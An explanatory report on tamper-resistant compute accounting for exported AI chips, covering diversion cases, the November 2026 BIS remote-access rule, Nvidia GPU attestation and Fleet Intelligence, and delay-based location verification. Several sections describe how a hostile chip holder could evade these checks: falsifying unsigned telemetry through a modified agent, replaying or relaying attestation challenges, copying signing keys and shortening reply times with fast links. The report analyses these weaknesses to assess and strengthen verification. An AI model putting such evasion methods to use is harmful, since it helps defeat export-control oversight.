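# Tamper-resistant compute accounting for exported AI chips: how it would work and how far it can be trusted

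## What happens to AI chips after export, and what could compute accounting add?

Compute accounting means keeping a trustworthy record of how much computation an AI chip or cluster of chips has done, and reporting it to an outside party. The record is tamper-resistant if the party holding the chip cannot easily falsify it. For exported chips, the idea is still largely a proposal. Much of the interest in it comes from governments' trouble finding out what happened to powerful chips after licensing their sale abroad.

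The AI chips discussed here are accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known. Their work is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. An Nvidia H100, which appears in several of the smuggling cases below, can do nearly a thousand trillion FLOPs per second at the 16-bit precision common in training.

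American companies have typically needed a licence to sell such chips to China since October 2022, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. The United States forbids sales to China of the A100, the H100 and the newer Blackwell family, and decides case by case on the H20 and H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. These rules govern the sale, and the authorities have to visit or ask the companies involved to find out what a chip does afterwards and for whom.

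### Three cases

A smuggler may carry a chip into a forbidden country, or a thief may take it from a warehouse. If the new owner runs the diverted chip on a private network with no internet connection, outsiders cannot see or query it. They can at least try to reach it if the owner leaves it online, perhaps because its users log in from elsewhere.

In the remaining case, misuse in place, the chip stays in the data centre for which the exporter obtained the licence, but the operator rents it to a customer who could not lawfully have bought it. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) opens with an example of this, in which a customer in a restricted country logs in to a legally installed chip.

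US Senator Tim Scott drew similar distinctions when he opened a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, listing "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His categories don't match the three cases exactly, because an intermediary can be involved in any of them. A shell company may forward chips to a hidden site, or install them in an ordinary data centre and rent them out.

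### How much hardware goes astray

Nobody has a good total for diverted AI chips. The $2.5 billion figure in much of the coverage comes from an indictment that federal prosecutors in New York unsealed in March 2026. The Justice Department announced it in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The indictment charges three men connected with an American server maker, but not the company itself, which press reports take to be Super Micro Computer.

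Prosecutors say a firm in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, and others repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them on to China. To get through a Commerce Department inspection, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun and an associate set out thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that the Southeast Asian firm bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that prosecutors specifically say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Headlines tend to conflate the two figures. The larger one may well be closer to the full amount diverted, but it is a total of the firm's purchases.

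Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The case against the others is unproven. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager, was still a fugitive when Sun pleaded guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

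In an earlier, smaller case, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas pleaded guilty over $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. He bought them from a North Carolina supplier through a company with virtually no assets, and described them on shipping papers as adapters and ordinary computer equipment. More than $50 million in wire transfers linked to China funded the scheme. Prosecutors said they had stopped roughly $100 million of the hardware from leaving the country, as reported in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The chips that arrived must therefore have been worth much less than $160 million.

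C4ADS, an American non-profit that works from public data, used trade records to identify three routes into China, according to a summary by Tom's Hardware. Chinese universities and research institutes buy restricted chips as part of large contracts with several vendors. C4ADS traced 56 such chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, after an earlier investigation had found $6.48 million sold this way. Traders also route chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, sometimes disguising the shipment as a trip to a testing plant. C4ADS estimated that $13.4 million worth of chips took this route from 2022 to 2025. The largest route runs through nested shell companies.

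The institute purchases and the transshipments total about $22 million, under one per cent of the purchases in the New York indictment. But C4ADS counted only records that name the chip, so a shipment declared as "adapter modules" would not appear in its data. The same article cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smuggled GPUs make up around a third of China's AI computing power, possibly most of it. The gap between that estimate and $22 million indicates how poorly paper records capture the trade.

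AI models themselves can also provide evidence of which chips were used. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* describes how Unemployment Labs, a small research organisation, studied the published weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) of Chinese models. Developers begin training from random numbers whose exact pattern depends partly on the GPU that generated them, and traces of that pattern survive training. The researchers first tested their method on 24 models whose makers had disclosed their hardware, and it identified the hardware correctly each time. They then found patterns matching Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. They estimated that five training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips in all, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000.

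The fingerprint identifies only the hardware that set the model's starting values, and different hardware may have done the rest of the training. It also does not show where the chips were. The finished model looks the same whether they were in a hidden data centre in China or in a legal one in Malaysia, used remotely by a Chinese customer.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore with facilities in Malaysia, shows how slowly ordinary investigations can establish whether chips were diverted. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether the firm had diverted chips to China. In 2025, after officials inspected the company in person, the government opened a criminal investigation, which the Justice Department now leads. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, which means they need approval to receive American exports and will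 probably not get it, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The firm denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. The diversion is still only an allegation more than two years after the first inquiry.

Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate committee that when Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres, they got the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". He also said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He was plainer about smuggling in general, saying "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports both remarks, along with Huang's statement that he believed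 Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Huang's acknowledgement settles that smuggling happens, but not how much of it there is.

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, renting computing power was an easy way to avoid export controls on chips. BIS had long advised that a company selling computing time ships nothing to its customer and so falls outside export control. An interim rule, released by BIS on 16 November 2026 and in effect three days later, changes that for large users. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the main requirement is that an exporter must have a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau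 or a Group D:5 country. Group D:5 is a US list that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The threshold is 12 million "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of 750 from TechCrunch.

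Three features of the rule matter for compute accounting. First, it covers chips already installed. If an operator later turns lawful capacity over to a restricted customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs authorisation. Second, it adds together "linked data centers" that share work, so a customer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a job between buildings. Third, it binds whoever possesses the hardware, including operators who had no part in importing it. Data centres that already serve restricted customers on a significant scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule makes an exception for systems that only rank or recommend products and content.

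The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. The rule's legal basis is open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, but that Congress has not passed the bill and the agency has now acted without it.

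As these lawyers describe it, the rule relies on documents showing who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator will not supply the information, the exporter must assume the worst. A trustworthy record from the chips could check part of this, but it would count the FLOP performed, whereas the rule's threshold is set in TPP, which measures capacity. A tenant with 800 H100s exceeds the threshold even if the chips sit idle. A tenant with 700 stays below it, though running them at full speed for a year could in principle perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The count also would not identify the customer, so somebody would still have to connect the work to a tenant and the tenant to a parent company.

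### How a chip can vouch for itself

Firmware is the software that starts a device and runs its hardware, beneath the operating system and any program the user installs. Whoever controls the firmware largely controls what the chip reports about itself.

A signer uses a secret key to create a digital signature for a message, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with the secret key and that the message has not been altered since, but cannot produce a new signature. A chip's root of trust is the small part that holds such a secret key, and all the chip's other security claims depend on it.

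Attestation combines these. The verifier (the maker, a regulator or a treaty body) sends the chip a fresh random number. The root of trust computes a short fingerprint of the firmware now running, signs it together with the random number, and sends back the result. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's record of genuine chips, and the fingerprint against a list of approved firmware. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old recorded answer as a new one.

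Such a check would have been harder for the people with the hair dryer to cheat. Moving a serial number sticker to another box takes seconds, but an empty server has no key and cannot sign. They would have had to relay the inspector's question over a network to the real machine in China and send back its answer. Because this is possible, proving a chip's identity does not by itself prove its location.

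A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe while they are being used, even from the machine's operator. This makes it a natural place to put a program that counts computation and signs the total.

Cryptography of this kind can show who signed a message and whether it has changed, but not whether it is true. If the counter missed half the work, the wrong total still gets a valid signature. If the holder extracts the secret key, they can sign any message they like on an ordinary laptop.

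### Four functions

At least four functions are involved, and a chip could have any one without the others, although people in public debate tend to talk about "tracking" chips or a "kill switch" as though one device did everything.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is an attempt to locate chips. Huang told the Senate that the company has deployed it to help detect smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, is also mainly about location. Measuring means counting the work a chip does. Reporting means getting that count to a verifier, whether continuously over the internet or from a log that an inspector reads once a year. Disabling means stopping or slowing the chip, either by an outside command or because a permission stored inside it has expired.

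Compute accounting, in the strict sense, means measuring and reporting how much computation a chip performs. It doesn't require knowing where the chip is or being able to turn it off. A foreign buyer might therefore accept a meter but refuse an off switch that another government controls. A remote shutdown command also can't reach a chip that has no connection. A permission that expires works even on a disconnected chip, provided the holder can't tamper with the clock or counter that enforces it.

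### Three kinds of adversary

How much protection any of this needs depends on who holds the chip. Hsu was a broker, who buys hardware and resells it, and the New York indictment describes Sun as a "fixer". Brokers have money, freight contacts and false papers. They do not usually run the chips and only need to deliver goods that work. They have no laboratory, but they could buy a ready-made method of defeating a lock from someone who does.

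A commercial user working through shell companies wants the computation itself, often from thousands of chips and for years. It hides its identity mainly through who owns the companies that buy the chips. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* describes American firms under Chinese-owned control that buy Nvidia's best hardware. Such firms have leased or sold some of it to companies in Southeast Asia, though that alone does not show that a forbidden user had access to the chips. Such a user employs good engineers but needs a cluster that runs reliably, so an attack that risks ruining one chip in ten, or takes a technician a day per chip, may cost it more than the chips are worth.

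A state-backed organisation can use specialist laboratories, spend without expecting a return, and sacrifice some chips to learn how to break the rest. It may also want only a few chips. Thubron, in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, reports that the business-intelligence firm Wirescreen reviewed public procurement records and found about 500 instances between 2019 and 2025 of Chinese military units seeking Nvidia products, for uses that included simulating nuclear explosions. Some of these attempts may have failed. Many were for a single server with eight GPUs, far too few for a scheme designed to detect large training runs to notice.

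The table gives what each function could contribute in each case if it worked as intended and the holder had not defeated it.

| Function | Chip out of sight | Diverted chip still online | Chip misused in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | Silence shows that a chip is missing, not where it is | Strong: can reveal the wrong country | None: the chip is where it should be |
| Measuring | Useful only if someone later recovers the chip | Shows how heavily the new holder uses it | Shows how much work was done, not for whom |
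| Reporting | No channel; a missed report is a warning | Carries the evidence to the verifier | Lets a verifier compare chip records with customer records |
| Disabling | Works only through a permission that expires on the chip | Works by command or by expiry | Works, but may cut off lawful customers too |

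## What can today's chips prove about themselves?

Data-centre GPUs on sale today already have several of the features that compute accounting would need. Each carries its own secret key, checks its firmware when it starts, can answer an attestation request and keeps counts of its own activity. Makers added these features to protect customers' data and to help operators run large clusters, so they do not work together in the way compute accounting requires. Nvidia's GPUs sign statements about their identity and firmware, but their activity counts appear to leave the machine unsigned, through software that the holder controls.

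### Keys, firmware and counters

During manufacture, Nvidia permanently fixes a Device Identity Key in each GPU's silicon. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security study of Nvidia's GPUs, traces how the other protections build on that key. They rely on certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular device or authority. An Nvidia authority signs the GPU's certificate, a higher authority signs that authority's certificate, and the chain ends at a root certificate. The chain has five certificates, including the one for the key that signs attestation reports. A verifier that trusts the root can check the others itself.

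According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), the H100 also uses a procedure called secure boot, which allows the GPU to start only with firmware that passes verification. The GPU then derives its attestation key from a secret fixed in the hardware and fingerprints of the firmware it has loaded. If the GPU started with altered firmware despite this check, it would derive a different key and could not produce the approved version's signature.

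Performance counters are registers that count events inside the chip, and engineers use them to find out why a program is slow. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, which lists everything the company's monitoring software gathers, shows how much they already reveal. One reading gives the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were busy. These cores multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in training. Separate readings cover 16-bit, integer and double-precision work on those cores. Others give memory traffic, bytes sent over NVLink (Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs), power draw and energy used.

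Weeks of high tensor-core activity and heavy NVLink traffic would be fairly good evidence of a large training run. But these readings weren't designed to account for total use. The tensor-core reading is a ratio for one sampling period, so a missing period leaves a gap in the record. The energy counter keeps a running total, but it resets to zero whenever someone reloads the GPU's driver, the host software through which programs use the chip. Someone would also have to convert tensor-core activity into FLOP.

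### One attestation, step by step

The basic exchange of random number, fingerprint and signature works as follows on an Nvidia GPU. The details come mostly from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* and from Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service checks Nvidia GPUs together with Intel processors.

1. **Challenge.** The verifier picks a fresh random number, 32 bytes long in Nvidia's format, and sends it to software on the server that houses the GPU. That software passes it to the chip through the driver.
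2. **Measurement.** The GPU assembles a report. It contains fingerprints of the firmware and configuration, the random number, and a block of data identifying the firmware and driver versions.
3. **Signature.** The GPU signs the report with its attestation key. The driver hands the report and certificates back to the software on the host. Anyone controlling the host can delay or discard the report, but any change to it would spoil the signature.
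4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, and asks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It then compares each fingerprint with the values that Nvidia has published for approved firmware. Engineers call these "golden" values, and Nvidia produces them when it builds the firmware.
5. **Verdict.** The verifier issues a signed pass or fail, with the individual findings attached.

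For export control, the random number used in the check has to come from the verifier. Intel's service has an option for checking a GPU alone, in which the customer's own software generates the number. This is reasonable for a company examining its own machines, but a hostile holder could choose the number, save the chip's response, and present it weeks later, after selling the chip.

Intel publishes a sample verdict for two Blackwell GPUs. For each chip, it records that the random number matched, the signature was valid, secure boot was on, debugging access was off, and the firmware and driver versions agreed with Nvidia's reference values. The verdict has no field for hours of operation, work done or location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which proposes a way to add location, notes that Nvidia's attestation does not establish where the machine is.

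A pass also depends on trusting Nvidia to say what is genuine. Intel's service can use a local verifier instead of sending the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, but that verifier still relies on Nvidia for the reference values and the status of certificates. A treaty body that did not want to rely on a company would need its own way to examine the firmware, because a match shows only that the code is Nvidia's. Still, if Nvidia wrote firmware that counted FLOP for compute accounting, the same mechanism could show that a given chip was running it, assuming nobody had extracted the chip's key.

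### Why the host processor matters

A GPU relies on the host server's central processor (CPU) to start the program, prepare the data and send both over. In a cloud, the customer's program usually runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the real one with others. The operator controls the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines and can normally read their memory.

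Confidential computing keeps the operator from accessing the data being processed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent hardware. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the system encrypts both the link between CPU and GPU and the NVLink connections between GPUs. The GPU releases the session keys only after attestation succeeds.

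All of this needs a CPU with its own trusted execution environment (TEE). For the H100, that must be AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. Intel states that a GPU on its own "is not a complete TEE for confidential computing". The CPU holds the other end of the encrypted link, so an operator who can get into the program there can read the data before the CPU encrypts it, or change the instructions sent to the GPU, which will then carry them out. Intel therefore prefers a composite check, in which its own service examines the CPU's evidence and sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia.

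Suppose a regulator put a metering program inside such a protected virtual machine to count the jobs it sends to the GPU and sign the total. The total would be only as trustworthy as the CPU's protection, however well Nvidia had guarded the GPU. It would also miss any work the holder did after restarting the machine in ordinary mode, since the operator has to switch confidential computing on. Counting inside the GPU would avoid some of these problems, but it would need at least new firmware.

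### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, is the closest thing in use to a system that reports on exported chips. According to Nvidia's installation guide, the service's attestation works only on machines with confidential computing turned off.

The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent runs on the host and gathers telemetry, meaning regular automatic readings, on the GPUs, the CPU, the disks and the network. It sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer views them on a dashboard. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, a new machine takes one to five minutes to appear there. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change the period, so an auditor who arrives late might find that the data has been deleted.

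Besides the counters described above, the agent sends each GPU's serial number, the driver and firmware versions, and the server's private and public IP addresses. Once a day, or on demand, it also requests an attestation from each GPU that supports it and forwards the evidence to Nvidia's verification service. The service returns a pass or fail result, Nvidia said when it made the service generally available.

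Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It monitors the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but does not attest it. Hopper chips have the necessary keys, and Intel's service attests them in confidential mode, so the limit is in Fleet Intelligence, not the chips. Nvidia might be able to lift it, but has not announced that it will. The gap is a problem for export control because Hsu was buying H100s and H200s for China, and an inspector relying on Fleet Intelligence would have no signed evidence from those models.

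When Nvidia first announced the monitoring software, it said that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", and that the software could only read data, without changing how a GPU works. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that Nvidia might see a chip in a forbidden country but would have no technical means of deactivating it. Outsiders can check whether the software agent only reads data, because Nvidia publishes its source code, but they have to take Nvidia's word for the claim about the GPUs.

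### Which figures does the chip sign?

Nvidia's *attestation* (2026), the part of the agent's public code that handles attestation, gives each item of evidence fields for the chip's architecture, the certificate, the evidence itself, the random number, and the driver and firmware versions. None of the fields is for tensor-core activity, energy or any other usage figure.

Usage figures take another route. Nvidia's *Architecture*, a document in the agent's code repository, shows them passing from the GPU to the driver, through two layers of Nvidia's management software, and then to the agent, which packages them for export. All of this software runs on the holder's server. Nvidia's list of the data collected does not mention the chip signing any of these readings.

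| Value | How it leaves the server | Signed by the GPU? |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity, firmware fingerprints, reply to the random number | In the attestation evidence | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Serial number and versions shown in the inventory | Agent reads them from host software | No signature documented, but Nvidia can compare the versions with the evidence |
| Tensor-core activity, NVLink traffic, power, energy | Driver, management software, agent | No signature documented |
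| Public internet address | Agent reports it | No |
| "Compute zone", the label for a site | Operator assigns it | No |

So the documents suggest that the agent only relays usage figures, although Nvidia does not say so outright. Some doubt remains because the attestation code is from version 1.2.1, published in April 2026, which Nvidia has since replaced. The published code also covers only the agent, not the cloud service, where Nvidia may run further checks on what it receives.

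If the figures are indeed unsigned, a holder could falsify them in several ways. The agent is open source, so a competent programmer can write a version that reports GPUs as idle while they train a model. The holder may not even need to modify the agent. Nvidia's *Usage*, the manual for the agent's commands, shows that the operator can set the network address from which the agent collects its GPU readings, and a program at that address could supply invented ones. The agent identifies itself to Nvidia with a token from the customer's account, which shows which customer is reporting but not whether the numbers came from a chip.

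The same cluster could therefore send Nvidia a genuine attestation and a made-up utilisation graph. This is a minor flaw in a maintenance tool, since users have no reason to deceive themselves about their own machines, but it matters much more if a government relies on the graph.

The dashboard's location label also comes from the customer, since new machines appear as "Unassigned" until the customer places them in a compute zone. The public internet address is better evidence, but it may belong to an intermediary server that the operator routes traffic through. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia could estimate a chip's country from how long messages took to reach Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's list of collected data does not include this delay, though its servers could perhaps time the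 messages without help from the agent.

### From optional tool to requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service for keeping data centres running. Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to take part. Nvidia made the software generally available for free in May 2026, after trials with cloud companies including Lambda and IREN. In its announcement, Nvidia discussed overheating, misconfigured drivers and wasted capacity, but did not mention export controls.

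By early November, enrolment was no longer voluntary for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which was relaying a Bloomberg report. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which Nvidia could withhold from companies that didn't enrol. Elsewhere the service remained voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using it.

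On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the hardware is still there. For scale, Nvidia's own cloud service runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Reports of the 100,000 figure do not break it down by country or chip generation, so it is unclear how many of those chips can produce signed evidence.

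CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* explains that the system is supposed to help during Commerce Department audits by verifying which chips an operator has and where they are. Nvidia has not given a timetable for the requirement or said how location will be checked in an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a company that refuses.

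Presumably the main sanction is cutting off supply. That should work on a neocloud that hopes to buy the next generation of chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. The threat of losing supply would have much less effect on a shell company set up for a single large purchase, which has no later order to lose. The requirement, as reported, also covers only neoclouds, whereas C4ADS found restricted chips reaching Chinese universities through ordinary procurement contracts. Huang himself wrote in his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

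### What a pass shows, and what silence shows

If an operator in Malaysia installs the agent on a Blackwell cluster and passes the check every day, each pass shows that a particular genuine GPU had power, ran approved firmware and answered within the past day. This assumes that Nvidia chooses the random numbers, as the agent's settings suggest.

Everything else in the report depends on the operator's honesty. The data is still useful when the operator is honest. A regulator could compare months of utilisation data with the customer records that the remote-access rule requires, and ask about a tenant whose declared business doesn't explain why a cluster is running at full capacity. Faking the data consistently, so that power, temperature and network traffic all agree, would take some effort, and an operator caught doing it could not easily blame a clerical error. But a good programmer could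 do it without a laboratory.

A missing report is harder to interpret. The operator can stop the agent with one command and remove its credentials with another. The manual suggests removing the credentials when retiring a machine or fixing a login problem, so a chip may stop reporting for routine reasons. It may also have broken down, lost its network connection or been shipped to Shenzhen. The fault can also be on the verifier's side, since Intel warns that its composite check returns no verdict when Nvidia's service is down.

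Patterns across many chips help somewhat. Suppose that one per cent of a 10,000-GPU cluster is out of service on an average day. A hundred chips failing to report would then be normal, and an inspector would learn little from the total. If the same hundred serial numbers were missing for two months, or a whole building stopped reporting at once, the inspector would have good reason to visit. Even then, the inspector would know only that the chips had stopped reporting, because Nvidia can't distinguish a server whose agent the operator has switched off from one that has left the country.

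Nvidia can also notice missing reports only from chips that it expects to hear from, so it would miss a chip that a broker diverts before anyone enrols it. To catch such a chip, someone would have to match Nvidia's sales against the list of enrolled chips, tracing each one through the server makers and resellers in between. Nvidia has not said that it does this. An operator who misuses chips without moving them can leave the agent running, and the GPUs will keep reporting and pass their check every day.

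## How can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

A GPU that passes attestation could be anywhere with a network connection. Timing how long the chip takes to answer a server narrows down its location, because no signal travels faster than light. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's signed answer a few thousandths of a second after sending a request, the chip must be fairly close to Kuala Lumpur.

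Researchers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification. A ping is a short message sent only to get a quick reply. The idea of using this method on exported chips goes back at least to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The institute judged that software alone could probably verify chips' locations this way in the near future.

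### From reply time to distance

The verifier needs "landmarks", which are servers that it trusts, in places that it knows. One check goes like this:

1. The landmark picks a fresh random number, starts its clock and sends the number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
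4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, which is a thousandth of a second. The signal has to go out and come back within the measured time, so the chip can be no farther away than half the distance light covers in that time. If *t* is the round-trip time and *c* the speed of light, the distance *d* from landmark to chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

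If the landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets the chip's answer after 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 8 / 2 = 1,200 km away, because light travels 300 km per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip is not in China. Light travels about a third slower in ordinary glass fibre, so the limit is about 800 km if the signal went by fibre all the way.

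A circle with a radius of 1,200 km around Kuala Lumpur reaches as far as Bangkok and Jakarta, so the check shows that the chip is outside China but not that it is in Malaysia. That may be enough for export control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. A licence tied to one building would need a tighter limit. The verifier could use several landmarks and see where their circles overlap, or put a landmark in the same city as the chip. A reply within one millisecond would then place the chip within 150 km of that landmark.

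### Why delay errs in one direction

Cables rarely run straight between two cities, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign, all of which lengthens the round trip. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the upper limit on the chip's distance, so the check might show only that a chip across the street from the landmark is within 1,200 km. The limit is still true, because none of these delays can make a distant chip look close. Congestion varies, so the landmark can also reduce its effect by repeating the check and keeping the fastest reply.

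Signing time could greatly increase the distance limit. A signal needs at least 3 milliseconds to travel through fibre from Kuala Lumpur to a chip in Johor, about 300 km away, and back. If signing took another 10 milliseconds, the 13-millisecond total would give a limit of 1,950 km, which would no longer exclude Hainan. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but only if it was sure that the holder couldn't make the chip sign faster.

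Timing also exposes relayed questions, which attestation alone can't detect. If someone in Malaysia forwarded the question to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, the round trip would add about 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) nevertheless warns that a holder could shorten the reply time with fast connections and "dark fibre" (cable that is in the ground but not in public use), and so make a chip appear to be somewhere else. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so this works only if the verifier assumes a lower speed. If a reply arrives after 15 milliseconds, the limit at the vacuum speed is 2,250 km, so the chip could be on Hainan. At the speed of ordinary fibre the limit is 1,500 km, and the verifier would conclude that the chip is outside China. A holder on Hainan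 could exploit that assumption with a microwave link or hollow-core fibre, both of which carry signals at nearly the vacuum speed. A verifier who estimates distance from typical internet speeds, which are lower still, is easier to fool.

Using the speed of light in a vacuum removes this weakness, but it requires landmarks close to the chips. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion. They also point out that an adversary who takes over a landmark can make it report false times.

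The method also works only if the signing key stays inside the chip. A laptop with a copied key, placed next to the landmark in Kuala Lumpur, would answer within a millisecond while the chip worked in Shenzhen. To counter this threat, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that each GPU be recognised by features of its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but the tests were too small to show whether the fingerprints would still be distinct among hundreds of thousands of chips.

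### Trials and costs

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia H100s, with ordinary servers rented from Google's cloud serving as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype as rudimentary. The article gives no distances or error rates and mentions no attempt to cheat the check. The demonstration is good evidence that chips already on the market can take part in such a check, but it reveals little about how the check would fare against a hostile operator.

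Nvidia has also built software that estimates a chip's location from message delays. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the company had shown it privately, expected to offer it on Blackwell chips first, and was looking into supporting older ones.

The cost estimates come mostly from IAPS. According to Transformer, IAPS estimated that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald use the same range and add less than $1 million for developing the firmware. In its 2024 report, IAPS also estimated that a software solution would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, presumably excluding most of those servers. Renting landmarks from cloud companies, as the H100 demonstration did, could save money, but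 the verifier would have to trust the cloud company about where each server is.

Even $12.5 million is small next to the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China within a few weeks in 2025. But the $12.5 million does not include paying people to investigate chips that fail the check, and those investigations could easily cost more.

### Inspectors, paperwork and satellites

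Avellar and Grunewald compare location checks that governments could introduce within about a year. They rate how reliably each would detect a violation by brokers, commercial users and state-backed organisations. The table gives their ratings and the main ways to evade each check.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access to the site | How a holder might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | High | Not invasive | Copy the key, or take over a landmark |
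| Inspection in person | High | Invasive | Show dummy or borrowed hardware |
| Random requests to send in a chip | High | Relatively invasive | Send a replica, or bring the chip back in time |
| Live video | Medium | Relatively invasive | Fake the video or stage the scene |
| Checks of export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forge the papers |

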